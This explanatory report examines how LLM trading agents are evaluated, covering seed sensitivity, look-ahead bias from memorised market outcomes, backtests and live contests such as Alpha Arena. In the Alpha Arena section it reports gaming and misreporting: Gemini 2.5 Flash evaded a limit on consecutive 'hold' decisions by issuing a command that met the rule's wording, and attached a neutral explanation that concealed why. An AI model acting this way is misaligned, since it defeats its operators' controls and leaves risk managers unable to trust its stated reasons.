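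Both rules would make exactly the same profit over a thousand days like Monday and Tuesday, but on Wednesday they place opposite orders. If bonds fall another 2% on Thursday, rule A loses £20,000 on the bonds it bought, while rule B avoids the same loss because it sold. If a central bank intervenes and bond prices recover, rule A does better. Days like Wednesday do happen. In 2022, as inflation and interest rates rose, American shares and American government bonds both lost value over the year.

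If A and B were two versions of a rented LLM, a firm might rerun its usual tests after the vendor's update, get the same score and wrongly conclude that nothing had changed. The tests would show the difference only if they included a day like Wednesday.

*When Valid Signals Fail* (Yang, 2026) illustrates how much a trading agent's results can depend on its random seed. Yang trained five copies of an agent on prices from 2023 and 2024, each with a different seed, and ran them through the first half of 2025, when American tariffs shook the markets. The average return was −5%, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points between copies. This would be a strict case of underspecification only if the copies had done equally well in ordinary conditions, but someone who had bought one of them would still have had little idea what return to expect. Users of a rented LLM are in a similar position,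 because the vendor usually offers one finished model and they never see how versions trained with other seeds would have behaved.

### What a calm decade can rule out

Suppose a fund's records cover ten years, or 2,500 trading days, without a crisis. If the chance of a crisis beginning on any given day is p, and the days are independent, the chance of 2,500 days without one is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 2,500 times. The largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

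(1 − p)^2500 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2500) ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12% a day

Over a year of 250 trading days, this becomes:

1 − (1 − 0.0012)^250 ≈ 0.26, or 26%

Ten years without a crisis are compatible with a yearly chance of a crisis as high as 25%. The true chance may be far lower, but ten years of data aren't enough to establish that. To bring that upper limit down to 1%, a fund would need about 300 years without a crisis.

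The calculation assumes that each day is an independent draw with the same odds, but in real markets calm and turbulent days come in runs. If markets passed through five-year phases, each either calm or crisis-prone throughout, the fund's ten years would amount to two observations instead of 2,500, and the same formula would allow up to a 78% chance that the next phase is crisis-prone.

Both figures concern only whether a crisis will come, not how the model would trade in one.

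### Markets that respond to their traders

Trades change the prices that traders are trying to predict. In what became known as the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated from past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new government policy, because people change their behaviour in response to it. Hall mentions it alongside Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people try to use it for control.

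Suppose that carmakers' shares have usually fallen by 4% and recovered within a week when the companies recalled vehicles but kept their profit forecasts. An LLM that bought the shares after each fall would usually have made money. But if enough funds now buy on the same headline, the shares will barely fall and there will be no recovery to profit from. Past prices don't reflect this effect because those buyers were not in the market at the time.

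In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026) had GPT-5 mini bid in a simulated electricity market for ten households selling solar power and ten buying it. Sellers could always sell to the grid at 10 cents a unit, and buyers could always buy from it at 20, so the theoretical equilibrium price was 15. Each model saw its last ten bids and results. Over 100 rounds, the price rose from about 14 cents to 18 and was still rising at the end, because the sellers kept finding that buyers would accept a little more. Nothing outside the market had changed, but the traders' own bidding made a buyer's early results a poor guide to its later ones.

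Some shocks also have no precedent from which to estimate their odds. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. On 20 April 2020, American crude oil for delivery in May closed at about −$37 a barrel because holders of the contracts had almost nowhere to store the oil. The price had never been below zero before, so traders couldn't have estimated the odds by counting past days. They could still have seen the danger by reasoning, since storage tanks were filling up and the exchange had warned that month that prices could turn negative. An LLM that had read about storage and futures contracts might have reasoned the same way, but a network trained only on past oil prices would have had no information about storage or the exchange's warning.

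### Whether wide reading helps

The best reason to expect LLMs to cope better than older models is that their training data covers several centuries of bank runs, bubbles, defaults and currency collapses, and a crisis with new price patterns can have familiar causes. *A theory of learning from different domains* offers some support, because a new market may differ less from the training data of a more broadly trained model. LLMs can also use information that has not yet affected prices, such as a government's announcement that it is closing shops. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, finds that text is particularly valuable when past numbers don't fully contain the signal, but it finds no established advantage for LLMs over specialised models in extending a series of numbers.

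A language model may have read about past crises and still fail to use that knowledge in a forecast. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave about 30 language models the early part of several data series in which growth accelerated until the trend broke. The series included American house prices up to December 2005 and consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations. The models assigned probabilities to a range of outcomes, and the scoring penalised probability placed far from the actual outcome. More capable models tended to do worse. For house prices 36 months ahead, the rank correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.67, where −1 would mean that forecasts got worse with every step up in capability. The more capable models had detected the accelerating growth and raised their highest estimates accordingly.

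The researchers first gave the models only unlabelled numbers. Telling them what the numbers were reversed the pattern for Covid cases and largely removed it for house prices, though some of this may be memory of what happened next (look-ahead bias). It made no difference for the hyperinflations, even though the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly about these episodes. In one forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but still followed the trend and gave central estimates about seven million times too high.

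The effect did not appear when growth was steady instead of accelerating. In those cases, more capable models did better, even if the series later crashed. The evidence is also limited because the researchers set reasoning models to think as little as possible in most of these tests, although in a separate test on a strategy game, the pattern was stronger in models that reasoned more. For trading, the result matters most in a bubble, when prices accelerate before they crash.

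### Whether LLMs adapt better than other models

Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *WhatIf-Bench*, tested how well models learn a relationship from the prompt and extend it. Each task showed how a quantity, such as the load on a data centre, had responded when its drivers changed, then asked for a forecast after one more change. In half the design the drivers returned to values the model had seen, and in the other half they moved outside that range. A score of 0% means no better than repeating the last value:

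| Model | Drivers at familiar values | Drivers outside the familiar range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | 49.0% | −6.7% |

In new conditions, the LLMs lost between a third and a half of their skill, so a good score in familiar conditions was a poor guide to how they would perform. But they kept far more of their skill than the simple models, which the researchers had deliberately left untuned.

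The LLMs' lead depended on how many drivers moved outside their familiar range at once. Both LLMs scored 75% when only one did, but with five, Claude fell to 19% and Gemini to 15%, behind the 27% of t0-gamma, a network built for forecasting. A financial crisis is more like the five-driver case, since interest rates, volatility and the supply of credit tend to move together. The test was also easier than a real market because its relationships never changed direction, whereas the link between shares and bonds can reverse.

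Claude's score outside the familiar range rose from 24% to 58% as the prompt included more past changes. An LLM might therefore improve as a crisis goes on, but it would place its first orders with the fewest examples to learn from. Hall also warns that a model that learns from its prompt may adjust too aggressively to new information.

Trading experiments have produced mixed results. Lotfi and colleagues compared LLM bidders with a simple learning program that tries different prices and increasingly repeats those that have paid best. When market conditions changed after the learning period, the program's results dropped sharply, while the LLM's held up. However, the LLM's prompt listed the grid's buying and selling prices, while the program could use only its own past rewards.

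In Yang's experiment, an LLM scored each day's news and a conventional trading network used the scores. During the tariff shock, this agent had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) of −0.41, against 0.01 for an agent that used only prices. In the calmer second half of 2025, the agent with news scores did better, at 1.00 against 0.81. The scores had predicted returns in earlier data, so they may have stopped being useful when markets became unusual. However, with only five copies of each agent, these differences could be due to chance. The network had also learned in calmer years how much weight to give the scores, so the LLM may not have caused the poor result.

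A model that writes out its reasoning may still fail at something new. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on puzzles that combined two operations on strings of letters. The models solved every puzzle with a familiar combination, but only 0.01% when the operations were familiar but the combination was new. In that second test, the written steps were correct but the final answers were wrong. Models trained on a few artificial puzzles are a poor guide to frontier models, but the result is still a reason to check whether an LLM's trading order follows from its analysis, even when the analysis looks sensible.

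### Human traders have the same problem

Most of the theoretical argument also applies to people. Two traders with equal records may react differently when shares and bonds fall together, and ten calm years don't show how a trader would handle a crisis. Long-Term Capital Management, whose founders included two future Nobel prize winners, nearly collapsed in 1998 after several years of high returns. The theory therefore doesn't show that an LLM would do worse than a person in a new market.

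Recent results suggest that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on average. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. One system ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. The human forecasts in that comparison were last collected in 2024, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar outcome against current professionals. They beat a team of the ten best bots by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points a question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

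LLMs have also done well at estimating economic data. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models with web search estimate 16 US economic indicators before the figures were released, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Over six months, GPT-5 matched the consensus of professional economists on the overall score.

Average performance can hide large differences between situations. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) found that LLMs' accuracy in predicting events after their training varied greatly with the subject and with how the question was asked. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested LLMs in live trading for 50 days and found that strong performance in one market did not carry over to others.

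Forecasting contests mostly ask whether something will happen, such as whether a price will pass a given level, but a trader also needs to know how far past that level it might go. When Merrill and colleagues scored the same forecasts both ways, more capable models scored better on the yes-or-no version and worse on the full range of outcomes. A model that matches superforecasters on yes-or-no questions can therefore still make large errors about extreme outcomes, which are the errors most likely to ruin a fund that trades with borrowed money. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about ranges of outcomes in the autumn of 2026.

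## Tests on past markets and the problem of remembered outcomes

A backtest applies a trading strategy to past market data to see how much it would have earned. It lets a fund that is considering an LLM test it on a past crash instead of waiting for a new one. But if an LLM does well in a backtest of March 2020, it may have predicted events from each day's news, or it may have drawn on later articles in its training data that described what happened.

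### The first headline tests

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, gave ChatGPT headlines about individual companies and asked whether each was good or bad news for the share price in the short term. They scored "good" as 1, "bad" as −1 and "uncertain" as 0. A simulated portfolio then bought shares with positive scores, bet against those with negative scores and closed its positions within about a day. The scores predicted returns even though nobody had trained the model for this task. In *The researchers that discovered ChatGPT can predict stock price movements*, a Fortune article, Brewster (2023) reported that the two researchers said ChatGPT could beat the market.

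The model could not have remembered the outcomes in this test, because all the headlines came from after its knowledge cutoff. LeCompte's *ChatGPT as Stock Sentiment Analyst* gives the original test period as October 2021 to December 2022. In the study's latest version, from October 2025, portfolios based on GPT-4's scores matched the direction of the market's first reaction on about 90% of days. Investors could not have profited from that reaction, because prices had already moved by the time they could trade. The scores also predicted a further drift in prices, especially for small companies and bad news. Investors could have traded on this drift, but LeCompte notes that the original results left out trading costs and included large temporary losses. Returns also declined as more people adopted LLMs.

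Fifteen months is a short record, and researchers who wanted a longer one had to include years that the models' training data covers.

### Why a correct forecast may be a memory

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million loan from the American government to make ingredients for Covid drugs. The next day its shares rose by about 318%. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B whether Kodak's shares had closed up or down on 29 July 2020. The prompt contained the company's name, ticker symbol and the date, but no news. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and it gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. If this model sees the headline about the loan in a backtest and calls it good news, nobody can tell whether the answer came from the headline or from the model's memory of the price rise.

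Ordinary look-ahead bias comes from a data mistake, such as using December's sales figures to predict November's share price, and a researcher can find it by checking dates. An LLM can have this bias even when everything in the prompt comes from the right period, because its weights contain what it learned from later text. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) give the example of a 2007 article about the housing market. A model trained only on earlier text might label it optimistic, while one trained on accounts of the 2008 crisis might label it negative. They suggest asking whether an analyst would answer differently after learning what happened next. Hindsight would not change an analyst's count of the words in a company report, but it would change a list of the report's risks, because it affects which remarks look like risks.

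They also prove that, without further assumptions, researchers cannot tell from a model's answers about the past how it would have performed without knowledge of the future. A correct forecast may come from good reasoning or from remembering the outcome. A wrong one may come from bad reasoning or from imitating what people believed at the time, so a poor backtest is as hard to interpret as a good one.

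The proof does not rule out tests that add an assumption. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, assume that some events were impossible to predict from the information supplied. They had a language model list the risks companies faced, based on their earnings calls (conference calls in which managers discuss results with investors), and pick election winners from candidates' biographies. For some calls held before the pandemic, the model listed Covid as a risk, which nobody could have inferred from an earnings call in 2019. This is firm evidence that the model used knowledge of later events, but the method works only for events that surprised everyone, and most share price movements are not of that kind.

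### How much the models remember

Lopez-Lira and colleagues measured the memory of OpenAI's GPT-4o directly. They asked for figures by name and date, such as the closing value of the S&P 500 on a particular day. They also showed the model a day's front-page headlines from the Wall Street Journal and asked for the date. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so they could compare its answers for the periods before and after:

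| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation, average error | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| GDP growth, average error | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500 daily close, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| S&P 500 daily direction, share correct | 80.6% | 45.7% |
| Year of the headlines, share correct | 98.5% | 28.8% |

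The results for economic figures after the cutoff are based on small samples, with 17 months of data for unemployment and inflation and six quarters for GDP. The results for daily index values are more reliable because they are based on 292 answers.

Memory is harder to detect when the prompt includes recent prices, as it would in most backtests. When the researchers supplied the previous two days' closing values, the average error for the S&P 500 was 0.50% before the cutoff and 0.64% after it. These errors are close because a model can get near the right level by repeating the previous day's value. But GPT-4o predicted the direction of the change correctly on 80.8% of days before the cutoff and 54.4% after it. Traders make money by getting the direction right, so a backtest's profits could depend heavily on memory even if the model's price estimates looked ordinary.

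Models also remember some companies' prices better than others. With no recent prices in the prompt, GPT-4o correctly gave the direction of monthly price changes over roughly the last ten years before the cutoff 79.5% of the time for the largest fifth of companies, but only 48.6% for the smallest fifth. A backtest on small companies is therefore less exposed to the problem, but it isn't necessarily safe, because a model can fail to recall something when asked one question and recall it when asked another.

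*Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, found patchier memory in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model's typical error on the unemployment rate fell from 0.67 percentage points for the 1940s to 0.07 for the 2010s. Its error on growth in industrial production fell from 14.7 points to 2.6, but even in recent decades it missed almost all of the quarterly swings.

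Even imperfect recall of past data can make a backtest unreliable. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of GDP and revise it later, so a trader at the time had only the first estimate. When Crane and colleagues asked Claude for first estimates, its answers blended the first and revised figures. They also asked, for each day over 60 weeks from January 2014, which month's data was the latest available for 13 economic indicators. On 20.2% of days, most of the answers for at least one indicator named a month whose data had not been released yet. Claude more often made the opposite mistake and named a month that was already out of date. An LLM simulating a trader in 2014 would therefore have some information too early and some too late. Crane and colleagues suggest that these errors partly offset each other, which would explain why LLMs' simulated forecasts look good but not impossibly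 good.

The researchers also looked for signs of leakage in Claude's errors. They told Claude to estimate each quarter's GDP growth without using later data, then checked whether its errors were related to the gap between the next quarter's actual growth and what professional forecasters had expected. A simple comparison found no relationship. Once they controlled for current and earlier growth and for the professionals' forecast, the relationship was clear both before and after 1990, though they left out 2020. They call this evidence preliminary, and its dependence on control variables is a good reason for caution.

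### Telling the model to forget

The cheapest remedy is to tell the model to use only what people knew at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010, then asked for GDP growth in each quarter and checked whether the model had put it on the correct side of 2.5%. The result depended on whether the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, or in the user's message:

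| Place of the instruction | Correct for 2011–2023 | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 98.0% of 50 answers | 1 |
| User's message only | 66.7% of 18 answers | 32 |
| Both | 69.2% of 13 answers | 38 |

The instruction had no visible effect when it appeared only in the system prompt. Putting it in the user's message clearly changed the model's behaviour, but a model that declines to give a figure may still remember it, and a lower score doesn't show whether the model has stopped using its memory or is imitating someone who knows less. The instruction was even less effective with daily share prices. Telling GPT-4o to use nothing from after the previous day lowered its accuracy in predicting the direction of the S&P 500 from 80.6% to 69.6%, but under the same instruction its accuracy was only 42.2% on days after its real cutoff.

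Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) show in *ChatMacro* that an LLM's accuracy in simulated past forecasts can be a poor guide to its accuracy in real time. When they had ChatGPT forecast American inflation as if from an earlier date, its accuracy was comparable to that of existing benchmarks. When they collected its forecasts in real time, before the figures existed, the forecasts were largely inaccurate and stale. LLMs can do much better in real time, as GPT-5 did with web search in tests by Zhao and colleagues.

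### Hiding the company's name

If the model doesn't know which company a headline is about, it shouldn't be able to recall what happened to the shares. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, tested this on GPT-3.5 using two collections of about 129,000 and 182,000 headlines. They replaced the names of each company and its best-known products with "Blahblahblah", since a headline about a new iPhone would identify Apple. Then they ran Lopez-Lira and Tang's trading strategy on the original and the altered headlines.

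Glasserman and Lin expected trading on the original headlines to earn more within the training period, because the model could use its memory. Headlines with the company's name hidden did better. They attribute this to a distraction effect, in which general knowledge of a company interferes with reading the headline. For example, "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow" is neither good nor bad news, but a model trained on text saying that Google did well in 2019 may classify it as good. They reason that memory of the next day's price can only raise the returns in a backtest, so distraction must have lowered them by more. After the training cutoff, the difference was no longer statistically significant, although there was borderline evidence that hiding the name still helped for larger companies. A backtest affected by memory can therefore understate a model's skill as well as overstate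 it.

A model can identify an anonymized company more easily from a long text than from a short one. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of earnings calls and asked GPT-4o to identify the company. It succeeded for every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, 66% of calls by large companies overall and 31% of calls by small ones. It named the furniture maker Ethan Allen, and the right quarter of 2018, from a passage about production bottlenecks, delayed shipments and changes in tax law. With single headlines, it named the right company only 7.5% of the time even among the largest firms, though this was still about five times the rate of random guessing.

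Tests on past crises have a more basic problem, because a model can recognize the crisis even when company names are removed. Glasserman and Lin replaced "Walgreens" in one headline to get "Blahblahblah 4Q Profit Falls as Overseas Unit Struggles Amid Pandemic", but any model trained on text from after 2020 can still tell roughly when this was and how the market did over the following months. Researchers could remove the mention of the pandemic too, but then the test would no longer show how the model responds to one.

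### Measuring how much memory helps

Gao and colleagues leave the headlines unchanged and measure whether memory contributes to the forecasts. For each headline, they ask the model a question like their Kodak one, giving a company and a date but no news. The lookahead propensity, or LAP, is the model's probability of "up" plus its probability of "down". It is close to 1 when the model answers "up" or "down" and close to 0 when it answers "unknown". Across 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, about 42% had an LAP of practically zero and about 23% had an LAP of at least 0.95.

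They then fit this equation:

next-day return = company effect + date effect + φ × LLM + η × LAP + δ × (LLM × LAP) + error

LLM is the model's score for the headline, which is −1, 0 or 1. The company effects remove differences between companies, and the date effects remove movements that affect all shares on the same day. The coefficient φ is the extra return associated with a one-step higher score when the model recalls nothing about the date. When its LAP is 1, the extra return is φ + δ, where δ is the interaction coefficient. If the score came only from the headline, the model's memory of the date should make no difference and δ should be zero.

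Gao and colleagues estimated φ at 0.141 percentage points and δ at 0.162, so a one-step better score went with a 0.14% higher return when the model had no recall of the outcome, and 0.30% higher when recall was certain. They found a similar but weaker pattern when the model predicted companies' investment spending from earnings calls.

The size of price moves could also explain the result. Models remember days that received heavy coverage, and prices tend to move a lot on those days. A headline score can only be −1, 0 or 1, so a model that simply read the news correctly would also appear to earn more per step on days like Kodak's. The test on headlines from 2024, after the model's cutoff, can't rule this out. The interaction was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers take as support for their explanation. But the highest LAP in that year was below 0.0001, and with so little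 variation an interaction would have been very hard to detect.

Across the whole 2024 sample, the headline scores still predicted returns. A score one step better went with a return 0.44% higher, compared with 0.21% in the earlier years. The two samples contain different news, so the larger difference doesn't mean the model had improved. Because the model could not have remembered the 2024 outcomes, the result shows a real ability to read headlines, in line with Lopez-Lira and Tang's original finding.

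The test can show that memory contributed to the forecasts, but it doesn't estimate how much or produce a corrected backtest. It also requires access to the probabilities of the model's answers. An LAP near zero doesn't prove that nothing leaked, because a model might fail to recall one day's closing price but still have read that the company went bankrupt a year later. An earlier version of the paper, *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026), estimated how likely it was that the prompt itself had appeared in the training data. The newer version tests for recall of the outcome instead, which is more relevant because a model can learn the outcome from a different article without having seen the headline in the test.

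### Testing only after the cutoff

The surest way to rule out memory is to test a model only on events from after its training. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that this should be the main test, and that the common practice of using a small amount of such data to confirm a long backtest is unsound. With few observations, a model that relied on memory in the backtest and one that did not can produce statistically indistinguishable results.

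Suppose a model correctly predicts whether the market will rise or fall on 55% of days. A researcher would need about 780 trading days, or just over three years, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from a coin toss at the usual 5% significance level. By then most funds would have switched to a newer model with a later training cutoff, and the test would have to start again.

Testing many companies at once produces results faster. Gao and colleagues had more than 7,500 headlines from 2024 alone, enough to show that the scores predicted returns. But the S&P 500 rose by about 23% that year, and testing more companies over the same period would not show whether the scores predict returns in other kinds of market.

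### Models trained only on the past

Researchers can also train a model on text up to a certain date and then test it on later events. Only a model limited in this way can be tested on a past crisis as a new event. For example, a model trained on text up to the end of 2019 would have no information about the pandemic, so its orders in a backtest of March 2020 could not be based on remembered outcomes.

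ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT are two model families built this way. In their developers' tests, portfolios based on the models' forecasts of returns from news performed as well as portfolios based on Meta's much larger Llama 3.1. This suggests that look-ahead bias was modest in that task, since models trained without later text did as well as one trained with it. The result fits Glasserman and Lin's finding that memory can hurt as well as help. The developers caution that the size of the bias depends on the model and the use. Findings about one-day reactions to headlines may not apply to an agent that decides whether to stay invested through a crash.

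The main weakness of date-limited models is their size. The DatedGPT models, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, have about one billion weights each. Gao and colleagues mention a newer model with four billion, trained on a trillion tokens. All are much smaller than the models that funds and brokers rent. Retraining a frontier model for every year of a backtest would cost far too much, and much less text exists for the earlier years. Later versions of DatedGPT also score better on general tests of language and reasoning, so a difference between the 2013 and 2024 versions in a trading test could come from ability as well as knowledge of events.

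A fund can use date-limited models to test without hindsight whether a news-based strategy would have worked in the past. It can't use them to learn what GPT or Claude would have done, because a small model's reaction to March 2020 is weak evidence of how a large one would have reacted. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, are more optimistic and argue that economists can manage leakage by choosing the model and research design carefully. That is reasonable advice for economists, who can choose whichever model suits the question, but a risk manager has to assess the model the firm actually uses.

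### Rising markets, falling markets and crises

Even if a model remembers nothing about the test period, a backtest's average can hide how its strategy performs in different market conditions. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) introduces FINSABER, software that tests LLM strategies over rolling periods, alongside simple trading rules and programs that learn by trial and error. One published result it re-examines, for the LLM trading system FinCon, covered only October 2022 to June 2023. The S&P 500 rose about 14% over those eight months, so a good result is weak evidence of how the system would perform in a long decline.

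Results from after the cutoff are somewhat reassuring about how well LLMs read headlines. The S&P 500 fell by about a tenth over Lopez-Lira and Tang's original test period and rose strongly in 2024, and LLM scores predicted the returns of individual shares in both periods. The two tests used different models and news sources, but the LLMs' ability to do this doesn't seem to depend on a rising market. However, both tests compared companies with one another over a single day. Yang's agent also had to decide how to use its news scores, and they didn't help it during the tariff shock of 2025.

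Crises are where memory distorts a backtest most. They produce an enormous amount of text, as journalists, researchers and official inquiries return to them for years. In the data from Gao and colleagues, the average LAP for headlines peaked at about 0.88 in 2020. For investment spending the averages were far lower, but the two highest peaks were in 2020 and 2008. Putting the 2020 average into their equation gives an extra return of about 0.28% for each step in the headline score:

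0.141 + 0.88 × 0.162 ≈ 0.28

In a new crisis, the outcome can't be in the model's training data, so its LAP would be close to zero and the same equation gives 0.14%, half as much. This is only an illustration, since part of the interaction may reflect the size of the news rather than memory. But it shows how a backtest could make a model look twice as good at reading news in a past crisis as it would be in the next one.

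The error would matter most to a fund that borrows. Suppose a backtest that includes 2020 shows a worst monthly loss of 4%, partly because the model recalled which shares would recover. A fund with £10 million of its own money and £90 million of loans would conclude that a bad month could cost it £4 million. If the figure without hindsight is 12%, a bad month would cost £12 million and wipe out the fund's own money.

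Memory can change what the model does as well as how well it performs. Share prices reached their low on 23 March 2020 and then recovered quickly. An LLM agent that buys heavily in a backtest of that week might look like the steadying buyer that regulators hope for in a panic, but it might equally be buying because its training data includes the recovery. The backtest can't show whether the same agent would sell in a new crisis, or would buy even as prices kept falling because the 2020 recovery features so prominently in that data.

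A fund could leave the well-known crises out of its backtest. The remaining years would be less contaminated by outcomes the model remembers, but they would also be mostly calm, so the results would be little help in predicting how the model would behave in a crash.

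## Trials in live markets

In a live trial, a model trades on current prices and news, so there is no look-ahead bias. According to a Bloomberg story carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026), this is why public trading contests between LLMs have multiplied.

A live trial takes as long as the period it covers, and researchers can't choose the market conditions. Most trials have lasted between two and ten weeks. If prices don't crash in those weeks, the trial provides no evidence about how the model would trade in a crash.

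Many trials also use paper trades, in which software records the model's orders without sending them to an exchange and calculates what they would have earned. This is cheap and safe, but the results may not reflect that a real order can get a worse price than the one on the screen.

### Alpha Arena's first season

The best-known trial with real money is Alpha Arena, run by the American startup Nof1. From 17 October to 3 November 2025, six models traded on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid with $10,000 each. They traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts let a trader bet on a rising price (go long) or a falling one (go short), usually with leverage. Leverage, the size of a position relative to the money behind it, was limited to 20 times.

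Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a trial in which each model received prices, trading volumes and technical indicators every two or three minutes. The models received no news, and their open positions were the only record they had of their earlier decisions. Each model replied with an order, a short justification and a plan for closing the position.

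One of Claude's trades shows how much depended on a single reply. On 19 October, with an account worth $10,259, Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position of about $67,000. It planned to sell if the price fell to $106,361, a 1.5% drop that would have cost a tenth of the account. Over almost 16 hours, the software asked Claude 443 times what to do, and each time Claude kept to its plan. Bitcoin then reached Claude's target of $111,000, and the position closed automatically with a profit of about $1,840 before fees.

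Most of the models finished with heavy losses, but published accounts disagree about their size. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives closing balances from Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) has different figures for the four losing models:

| Model | Return, from the founder's balances | Return, Sina |
|---|---|---|
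| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +4.9% | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −42.0% | −30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −45.6% | −56.7% |
| Grok 4 | −57.9% | −45.3% |
| GPT-5 | −58.7% | −62.7% |

By the founder's figures, the six accounts together lost about 30%.

The results would have looked very different if the competition had ended a week earlier. After nine days, DeepSeek was up 120% and Qwen 80%, according to ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition*. DeepSeek lost more than half of its account's value in the remaining eight days.

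Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, tested how easily luck could explain the mid-season gains by simulating random trades in the same coins, with similar leverage and frequency. Random trading did as well as the best model about 10% of the time. If that is the chance for one random trader, at least one of six independent random traders would do as well about 47% of the time. Ross concluded that the final results were also no better than random.

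The models' trading habits were more consistent than their profits. In Nof1's test runs before the contest, the profit rankings changed from run to run, but Claude rarely went short, while Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini shorted much more often. Qwen took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's. Gemini traded most often. Over the whole season, it made 238 trades and Qwen made 43, according to Sina.

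Nof1's instructions shaped some of these habits. In early runs, the models made so many quick trades for tiny gains that fees dominated the results, so Nof1 told them to place fewer, larger bets and to link the size of each bet to their stated confidence. Qwen routinely stated the highest confidence, which may partly explain why it bet the most. Stated confidence had no apparent connection with performance.

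In another test version, Nof1 allowed no more than three "hold" decisions in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning included complaints about this limit. The model then issued a command to set a new trading plan, which followed the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose, and went back to holding. The short explanation it attached to the command was neutral and did not mention the limit, so a risk manager who read only that explanation would not have known why the model issued the command.

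### The second contest

Nof1's next contest, season 1.5, is a reason to doubt that a model's habits carry over from one market to another.

The trial ran from 20 November to 3 December 2025, with eight models trading tokens that track American technology shares. Each model entered four contests with $10,000 of real money in each, for a total of $320,000 across all the models. One contest had no special constraints, one required the models to protect their capital, one let them see their rivals' results, and one involved high leverage. According to ForkLog, the models now had access to news and a memory in the unconstrained contest.

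The accounts together lost about a third of their value, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20, which had entered anonymously, had the best result, a 34.59% return in the contest where models could see their rivals' results. The website Aigazine reports Grok 4.20's other three returns as 3.66%, 1.93% and 0.48%. If those figures are right, Grok 4.20 produced four of the six profitable results, and the other seven models made money in only two of their 28.

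Qwen and DeepSeek, the two winners of the first season, were both down about 40% shortly after the second season ended, according to Aigazine. Qwen had also begun trading far more often. It made 43 trades in 17 days of the first season, but in the contest that Grok 4.20 won, it made 1,418 in two weeks, compared with Grok's 158.

Qwen's behaviour in the first season was a very poor guide to its later behaviour. The market, the instructions and the available information had all changed, so the trial can't show which change caused the difference. Nof1 also found the models highly sensitive to small changes in wording.

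Frequent trading is expensive when positions are large relative to the account. Suppose each purchase or sale costs 0.05% of the position, and the position is ten times the size of the account. Buying and then selling costs 1% of the account, so forty such round trips would use up about a third of it even if the model's trades broke even before costs.

Nof1's planned second season had not started by 27 November 2026, according to Sina. The company intends to test its own models for longer and to compare LLMs with simple strategies such as buying and holding, a comparison the first season lacked. Azhang told Bloomberg that LLMs need sophisticated supporting software even to have a chance of making money. That fits his results, but his company's business is software that private investors can use to build trading agents.

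Other contests have had similar outcomes. ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle followed 11 of them, and that the median model made a profit in only two. In each of the 11, at least one model made money, but this is no sign of skill, because if eight models each had a one-in-four chance of a profit, independently, at least one would make a profit 90% of the time.

### Paper trades and recent data

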